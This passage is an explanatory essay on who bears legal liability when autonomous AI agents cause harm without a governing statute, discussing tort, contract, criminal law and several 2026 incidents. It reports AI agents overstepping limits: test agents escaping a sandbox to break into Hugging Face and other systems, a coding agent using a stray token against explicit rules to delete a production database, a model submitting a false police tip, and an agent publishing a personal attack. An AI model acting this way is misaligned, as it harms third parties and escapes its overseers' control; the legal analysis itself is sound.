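# Who bears the loss when an autonomous AI agent causes harm and no statute says

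## How law responds to a harm no statute foresaw

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that plans and takes actions through software tools, over many steps, with little human intervention. Most agents today use a large language model to plan and tools such as a web browser, a database connection or a payment service to act. The tools make a legal difference because they let an agent act itself, whereas a person decides whether to act on a chatbot's text. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of an agent told to plan and book a holiday. The agent picks a destination, compares hotels within the budget, buys the flights and downloads the boarding passes. It may also agree the price of the room with the hotel's own agent, with nobody watching on either side.

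Suppose an AI agent booking a trip buys non-refundable flights for the wrong month, or finds the hotel full, breaks into the reservation system and cancels a stranger's booking to free up a room. Someone has lost money, and in most countries no statute on AI agents specifies who must compensate them. Legislative silence is the absence of such a rule, whatever the reason for it.

An AI agent cannot pay for the harm it causes. It has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, and claimants must sue a human being or company in the chain that put it to work. The developer trains the underlying model or builds the agent on top of it. Separate firms often do these two jobs, and others may supply the tools or data. The deployer uses the agent for its own purposes, as a travel company does when it offers customers a booking agent. The user gives the agent instructions and can also be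 the deployer, for instance when someone runs an agent on a laptop to deal with their own email. A third party is someone the agent harms who has no contract with its developer or deployer, such as a stranger who loses a room because of a booking agent's actions.

The parties along this chain differ in what they know and what they can control. In the spring of 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than twenty lawyers, officials and academics to study the problem, and its *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) records their discussions. The group observed that developers shape what an agent can do and how safely it does it, but know little about how people will use it. Companies further down the chain know how they will use it but can do little about its basic behaviour. The third party usually has neither knowledge nor control.

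### What a court applies when no statute does

A judge must decide a case even when no statute covers it. Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code, a judge who refuses to decide on the pretext that the law is silent commits a denial of justice. Judges in England and the United States have no such article, but they too must find for one side or the other. They apply the default rule, which holds until a legislature or the parties replace it.

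The broadest default is tort, the law of civil wrongs. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that tort law imposes on everyone a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. The duty does not depend on a contract. A company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so AI developers already had considerable exposure to liability before any legislature considered them.

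When no rule fits, or the claimant cannot prove what the rule requires, the court dismisses the claim and the victim bears the loss. Lawyers call this letting the loss lie where it falls. Dismissal allocates the loss as firmly as an award of damages would, but to the victim. This outcome is not always wrong. The Law Commission points out that plenty of harm between human beings brings no liability either, so whether a gap should be filled depends on whether the purposes of liability require it. The Singapore group agreed on four considerations that bear on the answer: holding people to account for their faults, compensating victims, deterring harmful conduct, and leaving room for innovation. These can conflict in a single case.

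### Four bodies of law

Contract law covers people who made an agreement. The traveller with flights in the wrong month sues the travel company and must prove that the two had a contract, that the company broke one of its terms, and that the breach caused a loss. The traveller often doesn't have to prove carelessness, unless the company promised only to take reasonable care. Courts usually award enough money to put the traveller in the position that proper performance would have, though they sometimes undo the deal instead. The parties can change these rules in advance, for example with a liability cap, which limits what one can recover from the other. But ordinarily only the parties can enforce a contract, so the stranger who lost the room can't sue on the travel company's promises to its customer.

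An injured person with no contract to rely on must turn to tort law. The most common claim is negligence, in which the claimant must show, on the balance of probabilities, that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a reasonably foreseeable kind of loss. A successful claimant wins compensation, and American courts may add punitive damages beyond the victim's loss for outrageous conduct. However, courts protect people from physical injury and property damage much more readily than from purely financial loss, which is what a booking or payment agent is likely to cause. Victims may also not know whom to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses AI to steal someone's bank login; the account holder may never learn that AI was involved.

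In criminal law the state prosecutes and must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. For most serious crimes, it must prove both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind (mens rea), meaning intent, knowledge or recklessness. The punishment is a fine or prison, and compensation for the victim is secondary. Since an AI agent is not a legal person, the guilty mind must be that of a human, or of a company through its people. The main US hacking statute requires intent, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), an account of Bloomberg's reporting. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

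Public enforcement also comes from the state, but through regulators and, in the United States, attorneys general, the chief legal officers of each state. They act under general statutes, such as consumer protection or privacy laws, that apply to companies whether or not they use AI. An enforcer normally has to show that the company broke the statute, but often doesn't have to show that anyone suffered a measurable loss. It can seek fines, orders to change a practice and sometimes refunds. Enforcers have already begun to act on agents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and more than a dozen state attorneys general have since asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

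### Proving fault, and reasoning from old cases

In tort, much depends on whether the victim must prove carelessness. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that has passed an enormous number of tests, meets every applicable standard, and injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. In a negligence claim, the family can probably show that the injury was foreseeable, because even a very small risk can count and the exact mechanism does not matter. But they may still lose, because the companies involved did not breach their duty of care if they took all reasonable precautions.

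Strict liability removes that defence, so the defendant pays whether or not it was careless. The common law reserves it for special cases, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a town. Product liability, a maker's liability for harm done by a defective product, is also called strict, though the victim still has to prove the defect, and van der Merwe and colleagues describe the American version as a mixture of strict and negligence-like standards. AI agents fit badly into either category at present. American courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and mostly decline to treat software as a product unless it comes inside a physical one. In England, strict liability for products does not cover pure software.

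The source of these rules depends on the legal tradition. In common-law systems, including England, Singapore and nearly all of the United States, judges made most of tort law by deciding cases, and each decision guides or binds later courts. Each American state has its own tort law. Civil-code systems, including France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, start from a comprehensive statute with broadly worded articles. The French code requires anyone whose fault causes harm to another to repair it, and a French judge can start from that rule in a case involving an AI agent. A civil-code country therefore nearly always has some statute to apply, even if no provision deals specifically with AI agents. The two traditions overlap, since French judges have developed a great deal of law from a few short articles and English judges spend much of their time reading statutes.

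Common-law judges deal with novelty by analogy. In 1932 the House of Lords considered a woman who said she had found a snail in her ginger beer. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone, yet the judges held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people who consume its products. Most modern negligence law grew from that decision. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of lawyers, expects the same method to work for AI. Its July 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI Harms under the Private Law of England and Wales*, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. According to the law firm summary in A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, its central conclusion is that autonomous systems raise no greater difficulty than earlier novelties did, and that courts can extend existing doctrine step by step. It is less clear how far a given analogy stretches.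 Some members of the Singapore group compared a misbehaving agent to the burst reservoir in *Rylands v Fletcher*, the English case of 1868 that made landowners strictly liable when something dangerous escapes from their land. Others did not accept that an agent is a dangerous thing.

Criminal courts cannot fill gaps in the law as tort courts can, because most legal systems hold that there can be no crime without a prior law defining it. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1812 that federal judges cannot create offences. The House of Lords confirmed in 2006 that English judges no longer can, and the European Court of Human Rights forbids courts to stretch an offence by analogy to the disadvantage of the accused. Tort law differs because the loss has already occurred and one of the two parties will bear it whatever the ruling, so the judge has to choose between them. In a criminal case the judge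 can acquit without anyone going to prison, whereas a conviction under a rule invented afterwards would punish someone who had no warning. Decisions about what deserves punishment also belong, on the usual view, to elected lawmakers. Judges can still apply an old offence to a new tool, so a person who sets an agent to commit fraud is guilty of fraud. But if no existing offence covers the conduct, only a legislature can make it a crime.

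### Neglect, deadlock and choice

A statute may fail to cover a harm because legislators never considered it or because they could not agree on what to do. Britain's product liability statute dates from 1987 and was written with tangible goods in mind. The Law Commission is now considering, in its *Product liability* project, whether the definition of a product should include software and AI systems. In the US Senate, lawmakers have considered AI safety but have not agreed. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that talks between the parties had stalled by late September 2026.

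Governments can also choose not to legislate, and the White House is the clearest example. On 15 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Wright, 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules would. Days after the hearing, Bessent accused the AI companies of wanting what he called a government "liability shield" and said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. The essay that set off the exchange, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow down and suggested that making safety standards legally binding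 would require government support, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026).

Taken literally, Bessent's formula that creators are liable for what they build is strict liability, which is harsher than the law it relies on. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. If the matter is left to lawsuits, plaintiffs would therefore mostly have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while the industry's norms about reasonable care are still forming.

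As of December 2026, the US Congress has not passed a statute on who is liable when an agent causes harm. Democrats are preparing bills that include company liability for when they take control in January, but any bill must get past a president who prefers a light touch, as Londono (2026) observes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. England relies on its common law while the Law Commission consults on product liability until 14 January 2027, and the final report is due late that year. Singapore has chosen to study the question before legislating, and most of IMDA's working group thought that contract and negligence could deal with many cases. The European Union's AI Act does not settle liability between private parties, but a separate directive on defective products, including software, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

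Lawyers and politicians disagree about what should decide these cases by default. Some hold that ordinary tort law is enough. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting of the Taskforce's statement, conceded to the Law Gazette that causation may be hard to prove but called the gap more theoretical than real. Others would let contracts decide, since the firms along the chain can price a risk before anything goes wrong. Some want criminal law to apply when an agent does something that would send a human to prison, and others argue that regulators can cope with their existing general powers. Weil thinks the gap is real, and so do the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concludes that some people harmed by AI will get no redress. Those who want to change the default disagree about how. One proposal would punish a careless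 company by making it pay more than the harm it caused, so that it takes more care or reveals what it knows. The opposite proposal would limit liability, for fear that open-ended claims would lead companies to keep useful agents off the market.

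## What autonomous agents have done and whom it hurt

A victim's legal options depend on their relationship to the agent before the harm. The booking example involved a customer with a contract and a stranger without one. A deployer can also be a victim when an agent wrecks its business, and it has contracts with the firms that supplied the agent. When an agent wrongs the public at large, there may be nobody with a loss big enough to sue over. Three incidents from 2026 and one older case cover these situations.

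### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the systems behind its live service had been broken into. An autonomous agent system had run the whole campaign, but the company did not yet know whose agents were involved or which model they ran on. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, had to solve a set of exercises called ExploitGym. By OpenAI's account, they went to extreme lengths for that narrow goal and took solutions from Hugging Face's database. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not asked them to break into another company.

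The campaign lasted about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, and the agents spent roughly two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's own systems (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, 2026). They entered on a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut them off on the Monday. Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 separate actions. According to the complaint that California's attorney general filed against OpenAI in November, hundreds of agents took part in the attack (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026) and around 1,200 used a message board (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026).

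Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort real threats from routine alerts, detected the intrusion, and the company's staff shut the agents out days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. OpenAI's first statement also credited its own security team with discovering the unusual activity. But according to Stanciuc's summary, California's complaint cites OpenAI's own account that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's staff noticed unusual activity on their own network without realising that another company was under attack.

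The known damage is limited. Dubach lists internal credentials, one database, groups of servers, some code repositories and five customer datasets that appeared to relate to the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or the software it ships, although that does not prove the agents touched nothing else. OpenAI has since found that its agents also used four accounts on four other companies' services.

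Hugging Face paid for the clean-up at first. It rebuilt servers, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their own access tokens, which passed a little of the work on to them. Staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran a freely downloadable model on its own machines.

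Most of this loss is staff time and secrecy, purely financial harm that courts are slower to compensate. Hugging Face also had nobody to sue until OpenAI came forward. California's AI safety law did not require OpenAI to do so. According to KQED, developers must notify the state only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes this kind of test.

OpenAI could have prevented much of this. It ran the models without the safeguards its public products carry, to measure their full ability, and later conceded that it needed stronger protections and closer monitoring during internal tests. California alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Hugging Face had a weakness to fix too, and after a break-in that ran over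 a weekend, it changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. OpenAI could point to that change if Hugging Face ever sued, because courts often reduce damages when the victim was also careless.

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Stanciuc reports that the earlier cases in the complaint include ones involving RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Agents also took data from Australian government websites, and in one case they gained administrator access to key systems at OpenAI itself. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and some of those agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. These employees are in a weaker position than Hugging Face was because they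 had no dealings with OpenAI and did not control the systems that held their records.

The 80 cases are losses of control, and many of them may have hurt nobody. In late July OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. In response to the lawsuit, it said that California is singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The California Attorney General argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

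Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar problem with a more ordinary cause. On four occasions, its Claude models got into strangers' systems during hacking tests that an outside partner had built. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the tests and the connection was live. A victim would find that kind of mistake easier to prove in a negligence claim than a failure to foresee what a model would do.

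Victims first have to find out that they were harmed, though. Anthropic discovered three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its tests, but it missed a fourth, from January 2026, which came to light only in August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, found nothing else of similar severity, and has told everyone affected. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed such failures, according to KQED, so there may well be other victims who do not know what happened to them.

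### PocketOS's database

PocketOS sells software that rental businesses, mostly car-hire firms, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In late April 2026 it was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent had deleted the company's live database and backups with a single command to Railway, which hosted them.

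PocketOS's AI agent was working in a staging environment, a separate area for testing changes, when it ran into a credential problem. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent found an access token for Railway in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the real data, which took about nine seconds. Nobody at PocketOS wanted the data deleted, and the agent broke the company's explicit safety rules.

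The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's AI incident entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old backup, so its customers were missing reservations and sign-ups they needed for the weekend. Railway later recovered the data from off-site backups, which made the permanent loss much smaller. But Crane wrote that some customers cannot operate without the software. Those rental companies bore part of the loss from the start, although it was PocketOS that chose to use the agent.

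Several companies could have prevented the loss, and each can blame someone else. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach, and Railway could have asked for confirmation before deleting anything. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reported that Crane blames both the coding tool and the host. Brinsa, a consultant, points out that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. This matters for liability because it draws attention to whoever granted the access, which here includes the victim.

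When somebody asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had violated, in what Crane called a written confession. The list is decent evidence that the rules were in place, but it doesn't reliably show why the agent broke them, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of an action whatever the real cause was.

A dispute over PocketOS's own loss would start with its contracts with Cursor and Railway. PocketOS could read their terms before relying on them, whereas Hugging Face had no chance to agree on terms with OpenAI for the test. The rental companies have contracts with PocketOS, so they might sue it. If Cursor's and Railway's terms cap their liability, PocketOS could owe its customers more than it can recover from its suppliers.

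### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description in the area at the time, though the website gave no description of the killer. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal details, buying things or sending anything destructive, but admitted that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

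Nobody set out to deceive the police, but Anthropic could easily have prevented the deception by forbidding the model to submit forms or by running the test on copies of web pages. It has now turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can catch such behaviour.

The tip did the police little harm at first, because their system flagged it as spam and no detective worked on it. Anthropic found it in its test logs only on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and disclosed it on 9 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes the tip in a group of cases that had "minimal real-world impact". That is fair, but the impact was small largely because of the spam filter.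 A detective who believed the tip might have wasted days on it or questioned an innocent person who lived nearby.

The police have little to sue for, because they lost almost nothing and American courts often refuse to let a city recover the cost of ordinary police work from whoever made it necessary. Someone the police wrongly questioned because of the tip would have a better claim, but might never learn that a machine wrote the tip. That leaves mainly the state's powers. Prosecutors would have to deal with the fact that no human meant to lie, while a regulator could examine how Anthropic ran the test.

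Other cases in Anthropic's report resemble the Hugging Face intrusion on a smaller scale. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. The operators of those sites are strangers who may have a tort claim, though probably not one worth the legal costs. Some of the sites belonged to government agencies, and Anthropic says it has notified each of them.

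### Customers, and the law open to each victim

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the best-known customer case, a chatbot rather than an agent misinformed a passenger about claiming a reduced fare after a death in the family. The airline did not intend the chatbot to contradict its policy, but it could have checked the chatbot's answers against that policy. The passenger paid the full fare and had to fight for the difference. A customer whose agent also books the ticket would have even less chance to notice such a mistake before paying.

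A claim can fail even when there is a body of law to base it on, and the state decides for itself whether to prosecute or take enforcement action.

| Incident | Victim | Bodies of law open to the victim |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, a stranger | Tort claim against OpenAI; prosecution or public enforcement if the state acts |
| Coding agent deletes PocketOS's database, April 2026 | PocketOS, the deployer | Contract claims against Cursor and Railway; possibly tort |
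| The same deletion | Rental companies, PocketOS's customers | Contract claim against PocketOS; possibly tort against its suppliers |
| Claude sends a false homicide tip, July 2026 | Philadelphia police and the public | Prosecution or public enforcement; tort only for someone who suffers a loss |
| Air Canada's chatbot misinforms a passenger | The passenger, a customer | Contract or tort claim against the airline; consumer protection law |

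## Negligence and product liability: the case that common law is enough

The view that existing law is enough is hardest to defend when the victim has no contract to rely on, as was the case with Hugging Face. Unless the state acts, such a victim can rely only on tort law.

Herbosch (2025) makes the fullest academic argument that tort law can handle harm caused by AI agents. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch, who teaches law at KU Leuven in Belgium, blames much of the worry on technological exceptionalism, the assumption that new technology requires new law. Courts already decide cases about complicated products that fail in unexpected ways and medical treatments whose effect on a particular patient nobody can establish. Herbosch argues that agents raise the same difficulties, so judges can refine the rules they have.

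The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce came to much the same view of English law in July 2026. Its statement is a prediction by specialist barristers about disputes that have mostly not reached the courts, and it does not bind any judge. In Singapore, most of IMDA's working group also thought negligence could cover many cases, but expected that the law might have to adapt to agents.

Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent built by a separate developer to clear old files out of its cloud storage. The agent comes across a working key to an engineering firm's storage and deletes the firm's records, which are worth $4 million. The firm has never dealt with the freight company or the developer.

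### The claim against the developer

The engineering firm must first show that the developer owed it a duty of care. Herbosch finds that American law commonly gives software makers a duty to build reliable software and a duty to give users adequate instructions for using it safely. In England, whether a duty exists depends on how general the product is. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks the developer of a narrowly targeted application may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard to detect and harmful. The company that trained the underlying model is less exposed to liability, because people can use a general-purpose model in countless ways its maker never foresaw.

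Whether a victim can recover in negligence also depends on the kind of loss. Courts disagree about whether deleting data damages property. If a judge treats the firm's loss as purely financial, American law recognises no general duty to avoid it. English judges usually ask whether the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant, which strangers can rarely show. Singapore's courts apply one test to every kind of loss, asking whether the damage was foreseeable, whether the parties were close enough in law, and whether any policy reason counts against a duty. That may give victims of financial loss a better chance. Elsewhere, the limits on recovering financial loss are a weakness in the case for relying on negligence, since most of the losses in the 2026 incidents were financial.

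The firm must then prove breach, meaning that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have. American courts often use Judge Learned Hand's 1947 cost-benefit test, under which a defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Expected harm is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of destroying a stranger's data worth $4 million, an expected harm of $80,000. For $40,000, the developer could add a safeguard, such as a check that the agent has permission to alter the storage it has reached. This would cut the chance to 0.5% and the expected harm to $20,000. Leaving out the safeguard is careless because it costs less than the $60,000 in expected harm it would prevent.

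The test also limits what the law requires. If the data were worth only $2 million, the same safeguard would reduce expected harm by only $30,000, and a reasonable developer could do without it. A developer that has installed the safeguard need not spend more than $20,000 on another, because only $20,000 of expected harm remains. If the agent destroys the data anyway, nobody was careless and the firm bears the loss.

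A developer has a weaker argument than a deployer that a safeguard costs too much, because it can build the safeguard once for all its customers. If a hundred customers run the agent at the same risk, a $40,000 safeguard that prevents $60,000 in expected harm per customer prevents $6 million in total.

Courts won't have such exact numbers in real cases. Herbosch points out that AI accuracy has no single measure and that extra training brings diminishing gains, so it is hard to say when a system is good enough. Even a system that outperforms a human might not be, because a cheap improvement might still be available. English judges also weigh the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the cost of preventing it, but they don't usually do the multiplication.

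To prove causation in a civil case, the firm must also show that its records would more likely than not have survived if the developer had taken reasonable care. The safeguard would have stopped three out of every four deletions, so the firm easily meets this standard and recovers the full $4 million.

Finally, the loss must not be too remote, which mostly means that it must be of a foreseeable kind. Some scholars see a gap because nobody can predict exactly what an agent will do. Herbosch replies that only the category of harm must be foreseeable. The developer needn't have foreseen that its agent would find that key and delete those records, only that an agent with the power to delete files might delete the wrong ones. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's similar view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for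 an AI's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

A lot therefore depends on how broadly a judge describes the kind of act. Herbosch argued partly from the premise that AI systems in 2025 did specific tasks and could cause only predictable harm, but conceded that more autonomous agents might change this. The agents of 2026 are much more general. Few people would have predicted that a model taking a hacking test would break into another company to find the answers. But each incident makes the next one easier to foresee. After the Hugging Face incident, a developer will struggle to persuade a judge that it did not foresee an agent escaping a test.

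If a criminal misuses the agent, however, the Taskforce compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, which is not usually liable for a stabbing because the attacker's decision breaks the chain of causation. It makes exceptions where the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. A&O Shearman doubts that the comparison is as strong as the Taskforce suggests, because a misused AI model could do far more widespread damage than a knife. It cites *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal found an arguable case against a shipbroker that had sold a vessel for scrap knowing that it would probably end up in a dangerous yard in Bangladesh.

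### The claim against the deployer

Suing the freight company involves the same steps, but it is less certain that the company owes a duty of care. Herbosch notes that people who deploy AI have no general duty of care. A doctor who uses an agent owes a duty to patients, and a driver who uses one owes a duty to other road users, but they would owe those duties whether or not they used an agent. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury must also take reasonable care. A freight company has no such established relationship with an engineering firm whose files its agent can access.

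If the freight company owed a duty of care, the firm can argue that it was negligent in choosing this agent for the job or in supervising it. The company could have limited which keys the agent could use, or required a person to approve deletions. The more the developer told the company about the agent's weaknesses, the more care Herbosch would expect from the company. Herbosch would also relax the standard slightly for people who watch an agent do routine work all day, because nobody stays alert indefinitely and constant warnings make people ignore the important ones.

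A deployer can argue that its agent's error did not cause the loss, because a careful clerk might have deleted the wrong files too. That defence would be weak here, because an ordinary clerk clearing out the company's own storage would hardly have used a stranger's key.

The firm can sue both companies, and a court can divide the damages between them. Herbosch thinks a developer is unlikely to escape liability just because the deployer was careless too, because American law recognises liability for enabling somebody else's negligence. If the engineering firm had itself been careless by leaving its key somewhere public, an English court could reduce its damages but not refuse them altogether, as the Taskforce stresses in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Courts in a handful of American states still refuse damages to careless victims.

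### Product liability

In the United States an injured stranger may also be able to sue the developer for selling a defective product. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a faulty sensor in a robot, and the seller is liable no matter how careful it was. A design defect makes every copy of the product unsafe. To identify one, some courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and others ask whether the seller could have reduced foreseeable risks with a reasonable alternative design. A product can also be defective because it lacks adequate warnings or instructions.

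Most mistakes by agents would count as design defects, because the agent worked as its developer had built it. In the freight example, the reasonable alternative design is the version with the $40,000 safeguard, and the judge would make the same calculation as in negligence. Herbosch accepts this, and points out that scholars who describe American product liability for AI as strict tend to rely on an outdated summary of the law. Herbosch mainly proposes treating bad training data as a manufacturing defect, reasoning that data resembles a component of the product. A developer that trained its agent on poor data would then be liable without proof of carelessness. No established case law supports this proposal yet.

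A failure-to-warn claim helps strangers even less. The developer has to warn whoever buys or runs the agent, so it might satisfy the law by warning the freight company about a risk to another firm, even if that firm never sees the warning.

American courts also have to decide whether an AI agent is a product. They are reluctant to treat software as one, and have sometimes classed software that provides information as a service. Herbosch expects them to accept AI agents as products, and the best-known chatbot ruling supports that view. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with a companion chatbot sued its maker. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas its characters expressed.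 By that reasoning, an agent that deletes files should be easier to classify as a product than a chatbot, since deleting a file expresses no idea. But the ruling came at an early stage, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it.

OpenAI won a ruling in a Georgia defamation suit, also in May 2025. The radio host Mark Walters had sued because ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters had to prove that OpenAI was at least careless. The judge found no evidence that OpenAI had taken less care than a reasonable company would, and gave weight to its efforts to reduce errors and its warnings to users.

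Even if every American court treated agents as products, the engineering firm might gain little, because product liability does not cover purely financial loss. It mainly protects people physically injured by a product.

English law is narrower still. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for death, personal injury and damage to private property. According to Whittaker in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the Act probably doesn't cover pure software, and closing that gap may take legislation. Singapore has no equivalent statute, so someone without a contract must usually prove negligence even when suing the maker of a defective machine.

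### Treating the agent as an employee

An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. If this vicarious liability covered AI agents, the engineering firm could recover from the freight company without proving any fault in how the company selected or supervised the agent.

The Taskforce concludes that English law doesn't make deployers vicariously liable for what their AI agents do. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that vicarious liability makes one person answer for a wrong for which another person is already liable. An AI agent cannot be liable for anything, so there is no liability for its deployer to share. The deployer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses an agent carelessly. Some organisations also owe duties they cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to keep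 its patients safe. A hospital would therefore probably be liable for harm from a faulty diagnostic agent even if it had taken every reasonable precaution, though it could ask the developer to contribute.

Some American scholars would go further. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that courts could plausibly extend employer liability to agents that act on behalf of their designers or users. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, argues in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that a company should be liable for an algorithm as it would be for an employee if the company substantially controls and substantially benefits from the algorithm. Otherwise a company could escape liability for its clerks' mistakes by replacing the clerks with software. This is a good argument, because the engineering firm loses the same records whether a clerk or an agent deletes them.

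The standard American summary of agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. American judges would have to change the law to treat it as one.

Judges would also have to decide when an agent was still doing its job. American employers usually escape liability when an employee goes off on a "frolic", leaving the job for the employee's own purposes. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) applies this rule to agents that drift from their instructions. In one of Yao's examples, a volunteer who maintains a software project said that a coding agent had published a personal attack on them after the project rejected its code. The operator had reportedly given the agent broad freedom to write code and blog, and had not read the post before it was published. The attack might count as authorised blogging or as a frolic. The comparison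 is awkward because an agent has no private affairs to pursue. Yao also applies strict product liability to drifting agents, which would give the victim a claim against the developer when the user is not liable.

### California and the defence of autonomy

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. Air Canada had made a similar argument when its chatbot misinformed the bereaved passenger, suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected this without relying on any statute and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

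A defendant in California can still raise other defences. It can present evidence that its conduct did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else, including the victim, was partly at fault. It can argue that it took reasonable care, because claimants must still prove a tort. Yao notes that the section also doesn't settle how to divide the loss between developer and user.

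So the developer in the freight example could not argue in a Californian court that the harm was the agent's doing and not its own, but it could argue that no reasonable developer would have expected an agent to use a stranger's key. The two arguments are similar, and defendants have a strong incentive to present the barred argument as the permitted one.

### The cost and difficulty of proof

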